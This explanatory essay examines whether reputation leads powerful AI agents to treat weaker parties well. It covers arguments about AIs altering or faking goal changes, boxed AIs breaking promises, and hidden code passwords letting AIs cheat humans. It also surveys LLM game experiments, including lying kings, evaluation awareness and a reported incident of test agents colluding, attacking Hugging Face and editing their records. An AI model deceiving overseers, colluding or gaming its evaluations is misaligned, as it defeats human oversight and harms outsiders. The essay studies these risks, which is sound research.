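If other agents can read A's goals, A may have a reason to change those goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI is likely to do this when it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goals. Bostrom had already noted that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal to win trust. Miller and colleagues treat this as one example of a change that almost any AI with rivals might make.

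The argument begins with a story about an AI that only wants paperclips and learns that its programmers will probably turn it off. Promising to look after them would be useless, because the AI would break the promise as soon as it could do so safely. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. Later it adds human flourishing to its goals, because people whose interests it ignored would have reason to fear it.

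Suppose an unmodified AI has a 20% chance of survival and would turn everything it controlled, worth 100, into paperclips, for an expected value of 20. If being modified to care about humans raises its chance of survival to 90% but leaves only half for paperclips, the expected value in paperclips is 45. The modification is better by the AI's original standard, and afterwards its concern for humans is real, so it would not depend on whether anyone was watching or whether the humans were still strong enough to turn the AI off.

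Who gets this concern depends on who has leverage when the AI makes the change. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by each giving half weight to the other's goal, and neither has a reason to include humans. The ability to change its own goals also makes an AI's threats more credible. An AI dividing $100 with a weaker partner could make itself hate any deal that gave it less than $80, and the partner might then have to accept $20.

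Concern for humans might also disappear in a later bargain. The paperclip and thumbtack allies then meet a powerful third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. Both allies serve their new, shared goals better by adopting the third AI's goals than by fighting it, so the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prevent this by refusing any change that its original goals would oppose. However, if the AI began with no concern for humans, this safeguard would protect its original goal of making paperclips but wouldn't protect humans.

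How much an AI would change its goals to attract allies depends on the competition it faces. An AI that is much stronger than everyone else has no reason to change them. One with a few powerful peers might change them somewhat. If many equally matched AIs are barely surviving, each might give up almost all its original goals to become a more attractive ally. These AIs would keep protecting humans only if the other AIs valued that protection.

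Miller and colleagues mention one way an AI might benefit from protecting humans. An AI that takes over the solar system could expect to meet alien peers eventually, and might conclude that they would infer something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth. But by then the aliens might be able to read its code, and they would learn more from that than from whether it had spared humans.

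### When seeming honest pays better

The paperclip AI would do even better if it could persuade its programmers that it had changed without changing. It would then keep all 100, so pretending is the better choice if it gives the AI more than a 45% chance of survival. Miller and colleagues recognise this problem, and also consider an AI that does change its goals but first hides a virus to change them back. The altered AI would have a reason to search for the virus, but others couldn't be sure it had found it.

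Some writers on AI risk think this incentive makes bargains with a superintelligence hopeless for humans. Suppose people have an AI locked in a box, and it promises them half the universe if they let it out. They study it, decide there is a 50% chance it is honest, and release it, because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than what a rival AI would leave them. But they would also have released a dishonest AI that looked the same, so the AI loses nothing by being dishonest and gets the whole universe instead of half.

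Let *k* be the chance that they release the AI if it is going to keep its promise, and *t* the chance if it is going to break it. If the promise is to give humans a share *s* of everything, planning to keep it pays when

*k*(1 − *s*) > *t*.

An AI that promised people half the universe would gain by keeping its word only if they were more than twice as likely to release a promise-keeper as a traitor. If it promised one millionth, the share Turchin thought an AI could easily spare, they would only have to be about one part in a million more likely to release the promise-keeper. The sceptics reply that a superintelligence could later examine exactly how people had made their decision. If it found that they had looked in the wrong part of its code, it could become almost certain that its honesty had made no difference.

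If the AI only considers what its actions will cause, even a favourable value of *k* gives it no reason to keep its promise once it is out of the box, because breaking the promise can't put it back. The calculation works only if the AI has already changed its goals, or if it follows whatever policy it would have wanted people to foresee, as the updateless agents in Oesterheld's work do.

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that AIs probably won't have a sense of honour to fill the gap. On this account, people evolved a distaste for cheating because a good reputation is valuable, and because natural selection couldn't easily produce people who cheated only when it was safe. This distaste is a shortcut, so it sometimes makes people keep promises they could profitably break. Training an AI would probably produce different shortcuts. Even human honour has often failed when one side was much stronger,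 as when European settlers broke treaties with Native Americans.

This is an argument about what is likely. Developers can train AIs to keep promises, and If Anyone Builds It accepts that weaker AIs may do so, but it expects them to stop as they become superintelligent. It compares a young AI's promise to one made at age four, which few people would feel bound by as adults. An AI with limited time to think might also find honesty more efficient than working out when it can cheat, although a more capable AI would need such shortcuts less.

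If Anyone Builds It is pessimistic about how far anyone can verify an AI's dispositions now. It argues that nobody can examine a young AI and work out how the superintelligence it grows into would make decisions. People can test how today's systems behave, but a system that passes may behave differently once it is stronger or knows that nobody is testing it. An AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way to know whether the tools showed what it was really thinking.

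A lab and its AI might fail to reach a deal even when both badly need one. In one example, both know that in two months a reckless competitor will build a superintelligence that destroys them. An honest AI would gain a lot by committing itself to treat humans well, but the lab can't distinguish it from a dishonest AI that says the same things.

The AI may be honest with some parties and dishonest with others. If Anyone Builds It considers it more likely that the AI would keep its promises only to those who could tell in advance whether it would, like a used-car salesman who sells good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. Such an AI could hide something like a password in an obscure part of its code, then cooperate with any AI able to find it and cheat the humans who couldn't. B could then verify that A was a perfectly reliable partner, but the community would learn nothing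 from this about its own safety.

If people could read minds well enough to detect all this, they might not need to bargain, because they could use the same knowledge to build an AI that wanted to treat them well. This reply is less convincing when somebody else has already built the AI that the community faces, because the community may be unable to replace it.

The community might do better by asking B to read A's code. B's accusation alone would be weak evidence, because B would have a motive to accuse an honest rival. But some kinds of deception are much easier to confirm than to find. If B points to a hidden password and explains what it does, people may be able to test the claim for themselves. B's silence wouldn't confirm that A is honest, because B might say nothing either if it had found nothing or if A had offered it half of the solar farms.

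## What language-model agents do in experiments

Researchers can already test parts of this with language models, because they control what each agent sees and can run the same game many times. An agent in these experiments is a language model that reads a description of a game and replies with a move. Researchers usually instruct it to earn as much as it can for itself, which gives it roughly the selfish goal A has in the example.

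The experiments bear on three questions that are easy to confuse. Do agents cooperate more when reputations are visible? Do they treat a partner differently if it can't repay them? And do they behave differently when they think nobody is watching?

### Reputation across generations

This line of research largely starts with *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which language models played a version of the donation game. Each agent began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles. Before deciding, the donor saw the recipient's resources and some information about its reputation. At the end, the higher-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote strategies after receiving advice from the survivors.

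*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that after ten generations, cooperation had increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hadn't increased reliably with Gemini 1.5, and had fallen with GPT-4o. All three had information about reputations, so having it wasn't enough to increase cooperation.

The cause of the changes is also unclear. New agents might have become more generous because generous agents survived, or because Claude tends to write generous strategies whatever the survivors advise. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* notes that the original design can't rule out the second explanation, and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to check for it.

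### When agents can gossip

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. The game that Vallinder and Hughes used ends after a fixed number of rounds. Because the last round is known, giving in any round is a mistake for a selfish donor, even if everyone can see it. Thompson's ruler faces the same problem when everyone knows the date on which machines will replace human work.

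Zhu and colleagues compared games in which helping could benefit the helper with games in which it couldn't. Partners never met twice, agents alternated between donor and recipient, and only the two agents involved saw what the donor did. In one version, nobody else found out. In the other, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones expressing different degrees of approval or disapproval.

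When the game has no fixed end, gossip makes cooperation an equilibrium if each round counts at least *c*/*b* as much as the one before, with *b* and *c* as in the earlier donation game. Without gossip, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to help. The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs, when each round counted 0.99 times as much as the one before.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
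|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

A "reasoning model" usually means one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but the table uses Zhu and colleagues' own labels. None of the four reasoning models ever helped without gossip, and all four usually helped with it, as the theory predicts for selfish agents. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping.

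The answer to the first question seems to be yes, at least when a good reputation can benefit an agent. However, the averages for Qwen3 and Kimi are uncertain, with standard errors of 24 and 16 percentage points. The reputation scores also imply that each agent was a donor only four times, although the game was described as endless.

Gossip worked even when some of it was false. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that praised each other, falsely accused the rest and never helped anyone. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these liars. But cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and hadn't agreed which meant good. As in the earlier models of standing, agents need to share a rule as well as information.

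However, this experiment has no weaker party. Every recipient soon becomes a donor, and every victim can tell the whole population what happened.

### A king and three peasants

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the others. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent scores a third of the dollars it takes plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool. What is left then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good.

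Borah ran four versions of the game, five times each, with eleven models:

- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees their choices and can then take up to $30.
- **King:** three peasants choose first, and the king can then take everything that remains.
- **Lying king:** the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is, and doesn't have to tell the truth.

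A competent selfish king would show considerable restraint. Suppose the peasants always take $15 each. A king that takes the remaining $75 in the first round scores 25 and gets nothing afterward. A king that takes only $15 scores 20 and leaves $60, which doubles to refill the pool. If the king does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth and last, it scores 245. For the same reason, Thompson's patient ruler taxes people instead of robbing them.

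Most of the models didn't manage this. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds for each of the six models Borah analysed most closely.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These kings hurt themselves along with the peasants. GPT-4o-mini took about 96% of what the peasants left and ruined the pool almost immediately in every run. Yet in a separate quiz, all six models scored 92% to 96% on choosing between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that earned more over several rounds. The experiment is therefore limited evidence of how a competent selfish AI would treat weaker parties. But it shows that an incentive to spare them doesn't protect them if the strong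 agent fails to act on it.

GPT-5 came closer to competent selfishness as the boss. It took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the workers did so only about 8% of the time, and the pool still survived all five runs. This is close to what Thompson calls skimming. GPT-5 did much worse as a king, partly because its peasants took too much as well. They often reasoned that holding back was pointless when the king could take everything, much as Thompson's workers stop producing when they expect to lose all their output.

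Borah also compared the kings' first moves with those of 19 people who played a similar one-round game in a 2011 experiment. The human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 and o3 took $12.60, but GPT-5 took $25.80, o4-mini $28.80, Llama $60.00 and GPT-4o-mini $72.60. The comparison is rough because the kings didn't all have the same amount available to take. Still, the language models had much more reason to hold back, because only they had later rounds at stake.

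The word "king" might have prompted some of this greedy behavior. To check, Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters and reran the king game with two models. GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five.

When kings could lie about the size of the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models. Most of them understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. Human readers classified samples of the agents' written reasoning, and judged 90% of GPT-4o's to be concerned with the group when it was an ordinary king, but 50% when it was a king that could lie.

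The answer to the second question also seems to be yes, since most models took more when they had more power. But the peasants had some power too, because they could take more in the next round, and nobody outside the game could reward a king for restraint.

Other experiments suggest that unequal partners can fare badly without a king. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents held back for each other's benefit when they valued the prize about equally. As the gap between their valuations grew, they switched abruptly to doing what was best for themselves. Colnaghi and colleagues' model of direct reciprocity has a similar threshold, beyond which the stronger side has no reason to cooperate.

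An agent can also be weak because it is too trusting. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a game in which agents announce whether they will choose a cheap or an expensive option and then choose. When a Llama agent played in a group of Claude agents, it chose the cheap option after the Claude agents announced it, but they chose the expensive one. The Llama agent earned 0.02 on average and the Claude agents earned 2.62. A Claude agent in a group of GPT agents earned the same as the GPT agents. The Claude majority chose the expensive option whatever the Llama agent announced, so the result doesn't show that the majority singled out a weak partner. The gap also depended on the game.

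### When nobody is watching

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested the third question in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the original table for A and B. They told some agents that future opponents would see their choice and that it would affect their reputation, and told others that the choice was anonymous and nobody would record it.

Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often in public than in private, compared with 3.9 points for models trained mainly to follow instructions. All the models were fairly small, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

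Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, studied punishment instead. They had GPT-4o agents play a version of the game in which Jordan and colleagues found that people trust those who punish selfishness. An agent watched somebody keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to make that person lose $6. The agent's next partner would learn what it had done in the public condition, but nobody would in the private condition.

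In a sample of 400, agents punished 64.8% of the time in public and 48.9% in private. About three quarters of the punishment remained in private, where it could bring no reward. Cross and colleagues conclude that both reputation and intrinsic moral motives play a part.

This conclusion fits people better than it fits AIs. Without assigned personalities, the agents punished every time. Cross and colleagues wanted agents that would reproduce human results, so they then gave the agents personal backgrounds and asked them to describe their approach to fairness. The 48.9% may reflect the mix of characters the researchers created more than any motive of GPT-4o's own.

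Neither experiment can settle what agents do when they *believe* they are unobserved. An agent told that its choice is private may not believe it, since somebody must be collecting the answers. The prisoner's dilemma is also famous enough that a model may recognise it as a test (researchers call this "evaluation awareness"). An agent that cooperates in private might be kind, or it might suspect that the promise of privacy is part of the test. Turchin's message to future AIs relies on the same suspicion.

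Agents that expect someone to check on them may also tamper with the evidence instead of behaving better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to alter their own records, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. The incident shows that AIs can cooperate on a large scale without being told to, and that this can be bad for outsiders.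 It can't show whether reputation would have restrained them, because the agents had a common aim and there was no comparison group in which agents that attacked would have lost their peers' help. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### Strategy or habit?

An agent that is kind in these games may have worked out that kindness benefits it, or it may be repeating a habit. Language models can pick up such habits from human writing, in which people often share, keep promises and condemn bullies. Later training can strengthen or weaken these habits. The difference matters because a habit, like benevolence for its own sake, might protect the community even when nobody is watching.

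In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models behaved strategically and some chat models behaved more habitually. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini helped 36% of the time, even though it could gain nothing by helping. Two of the four chat models never helped without gossip.

More reasoning can also make agents less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from what the others gave. When GPT-4o reasoned through five or six steps before answering, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, it cooperated in a third of 100 trials.

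*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less to such groups than other models did, and were less willing to pay to punish those who didn't contribute. The second result suggests that reasoning models are less suited to alliances against bullies, which need members who will accept a loss to punish someone else's attacker. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' game criticised defectors more than the chat models did, but criticism in that game was free.

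Borah's results don't fit very well with the idea that more capable models will simply follow their incentives. o4-mini, a reasoning model, ruined the pool even in most of the games among equals. It reasoned mostly about its own payoff, so it failed because it calculated badly or gave too little weight to future payoffs, not because it cared too much about the other players. Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may behave differently.

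Behaviour that looks strategic could also come from human text. Textbooks explain that a selfish player should always defect when a repeated game has a known end, so a model may be repeating that answer without calculating anything. Researchers could test this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer loses money. Replacing "king" with a letter removes the word's associations, but the game may still be recognisable.

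Another check is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which gives this game to several language models, points out that a gift can't be strategic because the recipient can't respond. It also warns that small changes in wording can affect models' decisions a lot. A gift would therefore be better evidence of a stable concern for others if the model gave under many different wordings.

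AI agents can respond to reputation without learning from human text. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that groups of people cooperated when they could identify one another but failed to do so when they were anonymous. Agents that learned through rewards, without a language model, showed the same difference. But the researchers had designed those agents to model cooperation based on reputation, so the result doesn't show that any AI that learns from rewards would develop a concern for reputation.

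### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests all three questions together. Zhu and colleagues varied what third parties could learn, but all their agents could eventually return help. Borah's kings had power over others but no peers to impress. Jung and colleagues varied whether agents expected an audience, but paired them with equals. Cross and colleagues let a third party punish selfishness, but didn't compare victims who could repay the third party with victims who couldn't.

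A suitable experiment could extend the donation game so that in every round each strong agent also meets a weak agent that never becomes a donor and can't send messages. The payoffs could be those of the earlier example with recipients who can never return help, in which robbing the weak brings 1, peers' help is worth 5 a round and each round counts 0.9 as much as the last. The researchers would program the peers, so that they knew exactly how the peers would respond to a robbery. They would tell the agent being tested how its peers would respond and how likely they were to find out.

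| Chance that peers find out | What peers do about a robbery | Selfish agent | Agent that values the weak enough to give up 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse to help the robber ever again | Spares | Spares |
| 10% | Refuse until the robber behaves well for a round | Robs | Spares |
| 1% | Refuse to help the robber ever again | Robs | Spares |
| 50% | Nothing | Robs | Spares |

The selfish agent's behaviour follows from the earlier thresholds for the chance of discovery, which were 3.7% if the loss of reputation is permanent and 22% if one good round repairs it.

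The last row can also reveal whether an agent behaves better when others can see it. People often do, and a model may have picked up the habit from human writing. Unlike either agent in the table, a model with this habit might rob the weak when peers have a 1% chance of finding out but spare them when the chance is 50%, even though the peers in that row do nothing when they find out.

To answer the second question, some runs would let the weak agent become a donor in the next round and refuse to help anyone who had robbed it. A robber would still gain 1 but would lose help worth 4.5, so a selfish agent should stop robbing even if its peers never found out. If the agent also spared weak agents that could never help it in return, and its peers had no way of finding out, strategy couldn't explain its restraint.

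The agents would have to believe what the researchers told them about observation. Practice rounds would help, because agents could see how often their peers discovered robberies. The researchers could also disguise the game as ordinary work, such as dividing computing power between large and small customers, and ask separate copies of the model whether they thought it was a test. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* used only five runs per condition. That would be too few here, because an agent that spares the weak 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of doing so in all five.

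A second stage would replace the programmed peers with language models and let them decide what counts as an offence. This would test relevance, which matters most for the weak and which none of these experiments examines directly. The peers might refuse to help anyone who robbed the weak, or they might adopt the narrower rule that ignores the weak. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has a design that could help here. One agent manages a group and can punish its members. Depending on the condition, everyone sees the punishment, only the punished agent sees it, or the punished agent learns only that it has lost something. Similar conditions could show whether peers still punish those who rob the weak when they get no credit for it.

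### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a test of how an AI treats agents less capable than itself. The test is based on how people treat animals. It is called the Shepherd Test because a shepherd looks after a flock, controls it and sometimes kills members of it. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment.

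The test checks whether the AI cares for weaker agents, influences or controls them, uses them for its own purposes even when this harms them, and morally justifies what it does. In the formal version, Bouneffouf and colleagues replace the justification with a score for how highly the AI ranks its own survival. Each of the four scores runs from 0 to 1. To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, and reach a threshold for care that lies in an intermediate range.

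An AI that looked after weaker agents and never exploited them would therefore fail the test, so passing doesn't show that an AI is kind. Bouneffouf and colleagues also write that an AI that passes would recognise the dangers of "domesticating" humans and avoid doing so, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores they require for use and control. The care score is more useful by itself, because they define it as care that brings the AI no direct benefit, which is close to final benevolence.

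In one example, a capable household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that often malfunctions, and a simulated pet that needs charging. The capable robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. If it frees the cleaning robot, it may do so only because clean floors raise its reward. Rescuing the toy when there is cleaning to do would be better evidence of care.

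The example can't show whether reputation would protect the toy, because no other powerful agent is present. A second capable robot could take B's part and decide whether to share its battery after learning how the first had treated the toy. It would see what happened only some of the time. If the first robot rescued the toy only when the second could see, its care would be instrumental, however good its moral justification.
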